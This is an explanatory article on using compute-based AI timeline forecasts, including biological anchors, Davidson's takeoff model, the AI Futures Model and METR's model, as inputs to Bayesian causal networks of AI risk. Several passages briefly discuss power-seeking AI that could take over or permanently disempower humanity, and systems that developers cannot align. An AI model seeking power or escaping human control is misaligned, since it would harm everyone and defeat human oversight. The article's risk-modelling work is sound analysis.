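# Using compute-based AI timeline forecasts as inputs to causal models of AI risk

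## Timeline models, causal risk networks and the link between them

Researchers use two kinds of quantitative model to study the dangers of advanced AI. A compute-based timeline model forecasts AI milestones by comparing the computation needed to train a system with the computation that will be available. A causal risk network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it, and analysts use it to calculate the chance of a harmful outcome. The arrival date of advanced AI is often an input to such a network, and its builders can take that date from a timeline model. Linking the two takes more than copying over a single date, because a timeline model produces a probability distribution over dates, and an early date may be correlated with other factors that affect risk, such as faster progress afterwards.

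### From computing power to a date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is an influential early timeline model. As Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*, it estimates when someone could afford to train an AI model about ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. When Karnofsky wrote, that would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the wealth of the world. Better hardware and software lower the cost while economic growth raises budgets, and the forecast date is when budgets reach the cost. Cotra put uncertainty on every quantity, so the report gives probabilities for a range of dates: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Newer forecasts are much earlier, but many still compare the resources that training requires with the resources available.

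In a toy timeline model, the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ computing operations, and the milestone is equally likely to require 10²⁹ or 10³¹. The supply of computation is equally likely to grow tenfold every year or tenfold every two years, regardless of the requirement. The arrival date, the year in which AI first reaches the milestone, follows from counting the tenfold steps between today's largest run and the requirement. A second, higher milestone requires ten times as much computation as the first, and the time between the two is the takeoff duration. In published models, the two milestones might be the automation of 20% and of 100% of cognitive tasks.

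| Operations required | Time for supply to grow tenfold | Arrival date | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 1 year | in 2 years | 1 year |
| 10²⁹ | 2 years | in 4 years | 2 years |
| 10³¹ | 1 year | in 4 years | 1 year |
| 10³¹ | 2 years | in 8 years | 2 years |

Each row has a probability of 25%.

Real models differ from this mainly in what they count as supply and how sharp the threshold is. Most count effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. A small current example is the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR. In it, physical computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and algorithmic efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year, so effective compute initially grows about thirteenfold a year. The share of AI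 research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve rather than jumping at a single crossing point, and moving from 50% to 73% of tasks takes a further gain in efficiency of between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. As AI takes over tasks, human researchers concentrate on the remaining ones and algorithms improve faster, which in turn speeds up automation.

### Distributions, draws and single numbers

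The four rows of the table make up a joint distribution of arrival date and takeoff duration, which gives the probability of each combination of the two. Adding the probabilities of rows that share an arrival date gives the marginal distribution of arrival date, which is the probability of each date regardless of takeoff duration. These probabilities are 25% for two years, 50% for four and 25% for eight. The marginal distribution of takeoff duration is 50% for one year and 50% for two.

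The two marginal distributions contain less information than the table. An analyst who had only the marginals would probably multiply them and get a 12.5% chance of the worst-looking case, arrival in two years followed by a one-year takeoff. In the table, that case has a 25% chance. Multiplying also gives a 12.5% chance of arrival in two years followed by a two-year takeoff, which the toy model cannot produce. The error comes from ignoring correlation, the tendency of two variables' values to go together. The usual correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1, is about 0.7 here. The growth rate of supply produces this correlation as a common cause, a variable that influences several others and so makes them correlate. Fast growth brings the first milestone sooner and shortens the wait for the second.

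A table of all cases becomes unmanageable with more than a few uncertain quantities, so modellers sample instead. A Monte Carlo draw is one randomly sampled set of input values together with the results the model computes from it. Kwa's model has eight parameters, and Kwa specified a plausible range for each and plotted 40 draws as trajectories. A few thousand draws, stored as rows, approximate the joint distribution, as long as the values in each row are kept together.

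A point estimate is one number, such as a median year, that stands in for a whole distribution. The 2032 in Kwa's title is one, and Kwa puts little weight on it. A median doesn't show how much earlier or later the event might come. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070.

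### A network with three nodes

Consider a risk network with three nodes: arrival date, readiness of safety methods, and catastrophe. One arrow runs from arrival date to readiness, and another from readiness to catastrophe. Each arrow has conditional probabilities attached, which are probabilities of one variable given the value of another. Suppose that safety methods have a 20% chance of being ready if AI arrives in two years, 60% if it arrives in four and 80% if it arrives in eight, and that the chance of catastrophe is 5% with ready methods and 40% without them. Arrival date is the input node, which means its values come from outside the network.

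Under the toy model's marginal distribution of dates, the chance of readiness is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.55. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.40, or about 21%. Using only the median date, four years, gives a 60% chance of readiness and a 19% chance of catastrophe. The gap is small in this case, and arises because arrival two years before the median lowers the chance of readiness by 40 percentage points, while arrival four years after it raises the chance by only 20.

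The diagram has no direct arrow from arrival date to catastrophe. Leaving it out means assuming that once we know whether safety methods are ready, the date makes no further difference to the probability of catastrophe. That assumption could easily be false, because an early arrival might also come before regulators have the staff or laws to respond. A modeller who believed this would have to add the arrow and specify more conditional probabilities.

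Diagrams of this sort are Bayesian networks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses them for cyberattacks, describes a directed acyclic graph in which each node is a conditional probability distribution. Acyclic means that no variable can influence itself through others. In Kwa's model, automation leads to better algorithms, which lead to more automation. Because this is a loop, a modeller has to either represent it with separate nodes for successive years or keep it outside the graph.

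*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two main advantages of causal risk networks. They make dependence between variables explicit, where simpler risk models often treat variables as independent or nearly so. They also allow updating on evidence, which the glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) mentions too. Evidence about an effect can change the probability of its cause. In the three-node example, learning that safety methods would be ready in time should cut the probability of arrival in two years from 25% to about 9%. *Open Problems* also notes that large networks require increasing amounts of computation and that it is difficult to get well-calibrated numbers from experts.

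Experts disagree a great deal about numbers like the 40% above, and some modellers represent this disagreement with a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over what a probability should be. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* keeps the spread of experts' estimates separate from first-order uncertainty about whether the outcome will happen.

An arrow in a Bayesian network only has to mean that one variable's probabilities depend on another's. To ask what would happen if somebody intervened, say by delaying the arrival date, an analyst must also assume that the arrows represent cause and effect. The network then gives a probability of catastrophe but doesn't recommend a decision. Influence diagrams add nodes for decisions and a node for the value of the outcome, so that a user can look for the choice with the highest expected value. In the example, a decision about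 how much to spend on safety research would have an arrow into readiness, and the value node would weigh the cost of the spending against the harm of a catastrophe.

### Why the date matters for risk

Safety research takes calendar time, and so does building institutions. The arrival date limits how much of it they get.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, puts the research half of this into an equation. Gan's model follows an AI company through its takeoff month by month, and its hazard, the monthly rate at which a permanent loss of human control occurs, is

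λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of spending a month at the current level of capability, k is the danger of each further step in capability, speed is the rate at which capability rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. With safety research at its baseline share of the company's computing power, S grows by about 0.086 a month, which halves every later hazard in roughly eight months. Gan chose this rate, which nobody has measured, so that a twelve-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, but Gan chose to read the 40% as the effect of such a pause.

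The equation also implies that more time is not always safer. If progress slows, the company spends more months at each dangerous level, and h accrues every month. Delay lowers total risk only if safety knowledge grows fast enough to outweigh the longer exposure. A risk network in which a later date can only help assumes that it does.

Gan takes the length of the takeoff, 18 months, from the same worked example as a single number. This probably does little harm when deciding whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research, because the length of the takeoff barely affects the answer. Lowering the starting risk of catastrophe from 75% to 25% does not move the threshold between the two sources either. However, the starting risk does affect the final risk, since the same front-loaded safety spending reduces 75% to 51% and 25% to 14%. A point estimate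 can therefore be good enough for choosing between policies but still be a poor basis for stating the level of risk.

Two papers on AI timelines describe the causal link from arrival date to readiness. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that some credible forecasters expect AI with general human-level ability within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, governments would have to radically compress much of their preparation, or events would overtake it. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast for an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to 2027. They also warned that companies are not on track to align such a system, that is, to make it pursue the goals its developers intend.

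### What can survive the import

The central question when importing a timeline forecast into a risk network is whether the network receives the forecast's spread and the correlations between its outputs, or only single numbers. Even if all of this is carried over, the forecast itself may be poor. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes in the biological assumptions can shift the date in Cotra's model by decades, and that neither it nor Tom Davidson's later takeoff model has been systematically and independently replicated. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to avoid optimising around point estimates. That advice gives a risk modeller some reason to keep the spread even when the forecast is shaky, since the spread records the forecasters' doubts.

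A timeline forecast can enter a causal risk network in three forms. The simplest is a single probability that the milestone arrives by a fixed date. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI uses this form, with 2070 as the date. In the toy example, it would be a 75% chance of arrival within five years. This figure is easy to state and to dispute, but the network no longer distinguishes arrival in two years from arrival in four, even though safety methods are three times as likely to be ready if the milestone arrives in four years.

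A modeller can instead transfer a distribution, as a file of Monte Carlo draws, a fitted curve or a table of date ranges with probabilities. This preserves the spread of dates, at least roughly, but may not preserve the correlations. Transferring the four rows of the toy table keeps the link between arrival date and takeoff duration, which would be lost if the modeller transferred two separate marginal distributions.

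The most demanding way to link the two models is to rebuild the timeline model inside the risk network, as the MTAIR project set out to do in its map of AI risk debates, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). Required computation and the growth of supply become nodes, with arrows to arrival date and takeoff duration. These two are then correlated because they share causes in the network, and a user can change the growth rate and see how both the date and the risk change. However, the modeller has to supply and defend every number in both models, and find an acyclic substitute for the timeline model's feedback loops.

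## What compute-based models produce and which outputs move together

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report estimates one quantity that a risk network can use, the year when someone can first afford to train transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did). Much of the uncertainty about that year comes from uncertainty about how much computation the training requires. Cotra estimated this requirement in six ways, each starting from a biological quantity, and gave each a weight.

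| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A roughly brain-sized network that learns within seconds or minutes whether it did well | 20% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
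| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and slow feedback | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that none of the six anchors is enough. Longer feedback times increase the computation needed, because a system that waits a month to learn whether a decision was good must process a month of experience to learn from each decision. The anchors are far apart, with a human lifetime at about 10²⁴ operations, before an upward adjustment for the inefficiency of machine learning, and evolution at about 10⁴¹.

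The dates from this mixture, which had a median around 2053, are now outdated. The distribution over requirements has stayed in use longer. The next model described here uses it unchanged, and the MTAIR project later built the anchors into its risk map.

A causal model that takes only the arrival year from a compute-based forecast leaves out why AI arrives then. Arrival in 2060 could result from a very large compute requirement, or from slow growth in budgets and slow progress in chips. AI is likely to improve at different rates around the time of arrival in these two cases, and a single date doesn't capture this difference.

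### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution for the requirement and added a second date. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that firms could adapt their workflows within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the AIs that would replace the workers. The 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as automated driving might reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

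The duration of takeoff depends on a distance and a speed. Davidson calls the distance the effective FLOP (floating-point operations) gap. It is the effective compute needed to train AGI divided by the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. AGI here means AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight orders seemed plausible to him. The speed is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, computation per dollar, and spending on the largest training run.

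A simple calculation that counts only human investment gives a slow takeoff. The effective compute of the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once companies can no longer devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to one run. At an average of 0.5 a year, growing by four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

Davidson then simulated the economy in more detail. Adding bottlenecks in the investment process lengthened the eight years to about twelve, and adding the effects of AI automation cut that to about five. AI speeds up improvements in software and chips by doing part of the work. It also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs. Investment has its own threshold, which Davidson calls wake-up. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors recognise its potential and increase spending faster.

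The last step was a Monte Carlo analysis, in which the median requirement was about 10³⁶ operations with 2022 algorithms. The final column below gives Davidson's own beliefs about takeoff, after he adjusted by eye for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the model leaves out.

| Percentile | AI could automate 20% of tasks | AI could automate all tasks | Takeoff in the model (years) | Takeoff in Davidson's judgement (years) |
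|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 2088.2 | after 2100 | 12.5 | 20 |

Each column of this table lists the percentiles of one variable, so the values in a row usually come from different simulated runs. For example, the two dates on the median row are 5.0 years apart, but the median takeoff is 2.9 years. The columns also cover different sets of runs, because the takeoff column leaves out the 11% in which full automation had not happened by 2100. Those runs probably include many of the slowest takeoffs, so the distribution of takeoffs across all runs should have a longer tail.

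Risk modelers also have to choose which takeoff duration to use. The median time from 20% to full automation is 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research, and 2.9 years for the general economy. Research reaches 20% earlier because, in some draws, AI research is much easier to automate than other work. The research figure is probably the better input for a risk model of AI systems that build their successors.

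Anyone using these outputs in a causal model should also note which version they come from. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the model's website gives a median date of 2045 and a median duration of 3.6 years. The difference between versions is small compared with the spread, but taking the date from one and the duration from another would mix two sets of assumptions.

Davidson's model has a median date for AGI ten years earlier than Cotra's, even though the compute requirement is the same. Davidson attributes the difference to larger maximum spending, AI's help with research, and the possibility of using enormous amounts of compute to run AI systems after training. The model can also provide dates for economic growth and partial automation, but not the date when AI becomes superhuman at deception or the probability that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. Davidson thinks it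 very likely that AI could permanently disempower humanity by the time of full automation, but the model doesn't produce that judgement, and a risk network would need its own conditional probability for it.

### Why early arrival and fast takeoff go together

In the previous section's toy model, the growth rate of supply affected both the date and the takeoff duration, so the two were correlated. The size of the requirement affected only the date, because the gap between the two milestones was fixed at a factor of ten. In the Full Takeoff Model, the requirement affects both the date and the duration.

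The compute required for AGI and the compute gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks move together partly because the first limits the second. If AGI requires a thousand times more effective compute than today's largest training run, and today's AI cannot yet automate 20% of tasks, then the gap must be less than a thousandfold. A higher requirement allows a larger gap but doesn't imply one.

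Leaving out impossible combinations creates a correlation between parameters that started out independent. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to be three or nine orders of magnitude above today's largest run, and the gap is equally likely to be two, four or six orders. Of the six combinations, the two that pair a requirement of three with a gap of four or six are impossible, which leaves gaps of two, two, four and six. The median gap falls from four to three, and the average gap is now two when the requirement is three and four when the requirement is nine. In Davidson's analysis, the same exclusion lowered the median gap from 4 to about 3.3 orders, which shortened the median takeoff from five years to about four. The possibility that research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortened it by roughly another year.

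The other reason is that companies have more room to increase spending if AGI is easy, because takeoff begins while the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's AI chips. A company using 0.1% of the chips can scale up a hundredfold by taking 10% of them, without waiting for new factories or better algorithms. If the gap is also small, that increase covers most of it. If AGI is hard, companies will probably have used up that room before takeoff starts, and they have to cross a wider gap at the speed at which the world can make chips and improve software.

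The correlation between takeoff duration and AGI arrival date depends on what an analyst holds fixed. Across all the model's runs, slower takeoffs tend to come with later AGI, but when the compute requirement for AGI is held constant, they come with earlier AGI. With that requirement fixed, a larger gap between the compute needed for 20% automation and for AGI means that AI reaches 20% automation with less compute. Investment and automated research then start to accelerate progress sooner, so AGI arrives earlier even though the takeoff lasts longer. If a risk network already has a node for the difficulty of AGI, an arrow from arrival date to takeoff duration should represent the relationship with difficulty held constant. Using the overall correlation for that arrow would count the effect of difficulty twice and could give the arrow the wrong sign.

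### The automation curve

The published criticism of the model concerns how it spreads tasks between easy and hard. The user sets the requirement for full automation and the gap between that and the requirement for automating 20% of tasks. The code calculates the rest of the curve from those two numbers. It divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and places the requirement for automating 5% of tasks nine and a half steps below the requirement for full automation.

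As a result, assuming that the hardest tasks need more compute makes the easiest tasks need less, which is hard to justify. With a requirement of 10³⁶ and a gap of 10⁴, AI can automate 20% of tasks at 10³² operations and 5% at about 10³⁰·⁶. If an analyst decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute and changes nothing else, the requirement becomes 10³⁹ and the gap becomes 10⁷. 20% automation stays at 10³², but 5% automation falls to 10²⁹·⁵, about a twelfth of what it was, so wake-up comes about two and a half years sooner.

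An alternative curve removes it by tying the lower levels to the 20% level alone. The choice of curve also matters if an algorithmic trick closes almost the whole gap once AI reaches 20% automation. AGI would then arrive little more than a year earlier under the original curve and 3.4 years earlier under the alternative.

Davidson's model supports the claim that slower takeoff means earlier AGI when difficulty is fixed. It does so by changing the gap while leaving the other parameters alone. A broader objection is that whatever slows takeoff may also affect those parameters. For example, if firms struggle to fit AI into their work, takeoff would be slower, and firms might also pay only for models that are cheap to run. With some plausible settings, slower takeoff then goes with later AGI. Davidson helped improve this criticism before it was published, but this does not show that he agrees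 with it.

The objection weakens the estimated date of wake-up more than the positive correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration, which has two fairly robust reasons behind it. If a modeller uses the years between wake-up and full automation as the warning time that governments get, the original curve could easily make that time too long in futures where the last tasks are hard.

The model's dates are also outdated. Davidson originally assumed that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, but later measurements showed growth of about twelvefold. With newer data, the same model predicts full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Anyone who wants to use the Full Takeoff Model's structure today should therefore rerun it with current data rather than copy the table above into a network.

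### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released a successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It also measures supply in effective compute, but it estimates how much is needed from trends in AI capabilities, whereas Cotra and Davidson used comparisons with the brain. The first version relied on METR's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if an AI can complete it at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

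The model has three stages. In the first, AI gradually takes over coding until the Automated Coder arrives. In the second, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, until a Superhuman AI Researcher can replace the whole human research staff. In the third, AI systems improve themselves, and the model tracks how long they take to reach milestones such as Top-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Whether the third stage is explosive depends mostly on how quickly research taste improves relative to how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

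A useful summary of that race is the ratio of the time each doubling of research speed takes to the time the previous doubling took, counting only gains in taste. If the ratio is below one, progress accelerates by itself. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, the ratio was below one in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Among simulations in which AI fully automated coding in 2027, it was below 0.7 in 35%. A network that sampled the arrival date and the takeoff independently would therefore roughly halve the model's probability of an explosive takeoff given an arrival in 2027.

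This correlation has two sources. Some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the coding milestone, so a high value brings the milestone forward and speeds up progress after it. The modellers also correlated the parameters for coding with those for research taste, because they expected an AI that improves quickly at one to improve quickly at the other. This second source is a judgement about the inputs, and sampling each parameter independently from its published range would remove it.

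Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, was not sure that the correlation is real. If AI arrives late, enormous amounts of computing power will have accumulated, and the first methods to cross the threshold may use it inefficiently. Improving them could then bring large gains in a short time, so a late arrival could lead to an extremely fast takeoff. This argument concerns the sign of the dependence between arrival date and takeoff speed, which more draws from the same model would not settle.

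The model has changed several times since. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

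In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the modellers prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of about 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028. Anthropic's surveys of its employees suggested a doubling time nearer 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

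The time horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, and the model's overall forecast is a weighted mixture of them. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if different people had chosen the parameters for each method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a wish to confirm existing views may have influenced the choices, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before setting the uplift parameters.

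The forecasting model changed in two other ways in August that matter when using its outputs in a causal model. It now simulates the training run needed to put software improvements into use, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Its forecasts are also explicitly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

### METR's simpler model and the shape of a trend

Some of the changes in August addressed an objection that Kwa raised in February, when METR published the eight-parameter model described in the previous section. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found that changing one of them could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before.

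A small calculation shows why this parameter has so much influence. Suppose AI's time horizon must double eight more times and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes equally long, the total is 32 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total is about 23 months, and the time horizon would become infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% more, the total is about 46 months. In the AI Futures Model, the doublings depend on effective compute, so any slowdown in the supply of chips lengthens the slow case further.

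By comparison, errors in measuring today's time horizon have a modest effect. In its January revision, METR (2026) reported an upper confidence bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon that was 2.3 times the central estimate. The difference is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the pace Kokotajlo assumed. The longest tasks are a bigger worry, because METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. A forecaster would need those tasks to tell whether the trend is bending.

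Kwa's model avoids the time horizon altogether. In symbols, its automation curve is

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E)),

where f is the share automated, C is physical computation, S is software efficiency, E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The parameter v sets how quickly gains in compute turn into automation. Software efficiency then grows according to

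S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

L is the human research workforce. Dividing it by 1 − f represents researchers concentrating on the tasks that AI can't yet do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and to computation. With a higher β, the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster.

Kwa drew the basic parameters independently, each from a triangular distribution. The outputs still move together because v, which sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute, is a common cause. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range for v, and more than a hundred-million-fold increase at the slow end. If effective compute grew thirteenfold a year, that would take under three years at the fast end and about seven and a half at the slow end, before counting any acceleration from automation or any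 slowdown in chips. A low v therefore delays 99% automation and also lengthens the period between 50% and 99%.

In METR's sensitivity analysis, v and β moved the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Kwa thought any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. METR's model does not represent research taste separately and never reaches full automation, so Kwa presents it as a model of when superhuman researchers arrive, not of the takeoff from them to superintelligence. Anyone building a causal network that needs both would have to get takeoff estimates elsewhere and specify how they correlate with the arrival date.

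### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The forecasts changed sharply in November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

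They responded partly by keeping the model and its parameter distributions but discarding the simulations that did not match an acceleration of 1.7 in November. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining simulations was February 2027. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the median moved later because this made the trend between the two months less steep. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their overall forecasts put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

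Filtering helps preserve a joint distribution because it keeps all the outputs of each surviving simulation together. But it relies heavily on simulations that the modellers had thought improbable. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 draws from the most aggressive distribution would survive. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had been wrong, and if its structure is at fault, the correlations between outputs in the surviving simulations may also be wrong.

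Outsiders cannot check all the evidence behind the change. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A modeller who uses the November forecast should probably include the uncertainty from the 1.3 to 3 range, because the filter used only a single value.

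Reactions differ mainly over what happens after AI automates AI research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings bear only on the automation of AI research. Sceptics about short timelines usually expect a later bottleneck, such as collecting data about fields other than AI, and evidence from inside an AI company does not address that.

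This disagreement concerns both the correlation and the date. In the AI Futures Model, general expertise follows from better AI research, so an early automated researcher makes a short takeoff likely. If Tadepalli's sceptics are right, the step from automated researcher to general expert depends on things that AI research speeds up much less. A risk network could include a node for this external bottleneck, with an arrow to takeoff duration, instead of adopting the timeline model's assumption.

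METR's time-horizon results also point to rapid progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

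*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the time horizon with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, the delay would be only about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings and each takes four months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the delay would keep growing, and a modeller could not correct for it by shifting the whole distribution by a fixed number of months.

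### Getting from percentiles back to draws

A risk modeller can keep any of these correlations only if the forecasters published more than a percentile table. If they published a model that others can run, the modeller can use it to generate as many joint draws as needed.

| Model | What is available | Why outputs move together |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Probabilities by year | There is only one date |
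| Full Takeoff Model | Percentile tables, scatter plots and a code repository | A shared requirement, excluded combinations and feedbacks |
| AI Futures Model | An interactive website with distributions and trajectories | Shared parameters and specified correlations between inputs |
| METR's simpler model | Forty plotted trajectories and a named notebook | Shared equations, with basic parameters drawn independently |

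Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the Full Takeoff Model, whose website also has a Monte Carlo analysis with a more aggressive distribution for the requirement. A modeller can use this analysis to test whether a risk estimate depends on Cotra's anchors. Outsiders have also run the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used it in December to study a proposed delay in using new models for AI research.

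Rerunning a model reproduces its simulated futures but not its makers' final forecasts, which often differ from the model's output. In December 2025, 43% of simulations with Lifland's settings went from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, while Lifland's own probability was 60%. Forecasters usually adjust one distribution at a time, and the adjusted numbers don't come from any set of simulated futures.

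Halstead avoided this problem in the August update of the AI Futures Project. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. To adjust the later milestones as well, Halstead reweighted the simulations so that their coding dates matched the new distribution, while each simulation kept its own takeoff. Halstead also capped some takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, and gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff of six months, to allow for unknown bottlenecks. The resulting personal forecast still consists of complete simulated futures, so a risk network could sample from it directly.

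## Matching definitions and conditions, and combining several forecasts

Before using a forecast, a modeller has to check which milestone it dates and which conditions it depends on. Even a set of complete simulated futures is the wrong input if its milestone is not the event in the risk network. If there are several forecasts, the modeller also has to decide how to combine them.

### Which milestone the network needs

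A causal model of AI takeover needs a forecast of when AI capable of taking over will arrive. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) called such AI an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans in this sense, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold, so some APS systems would not be dangerous. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

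None of the compute-based models described earlier forecasts APS systems. The table compares them with milestones that forecasters do use.

| Milestone | What has to happen | Difficulty for a takeover network |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | The change may include the catastrophe |
| AGI | AI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level | Many definitions leave out planning and strategic awareness |
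| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform humans at every task | Dangerous AI may need far fewer abilities |
| APS system | AI outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, makes plans and understands power | Compute-based models don't give a date for it |
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | It covers only coding |

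Transformative AI is an awkward input because AI that disempowered all of humanity would be transformative by definition. Carlsmith calls that transformation "the result, not the cause". The milestone can therefore include the outcome whose probability the network is meant to estimate.

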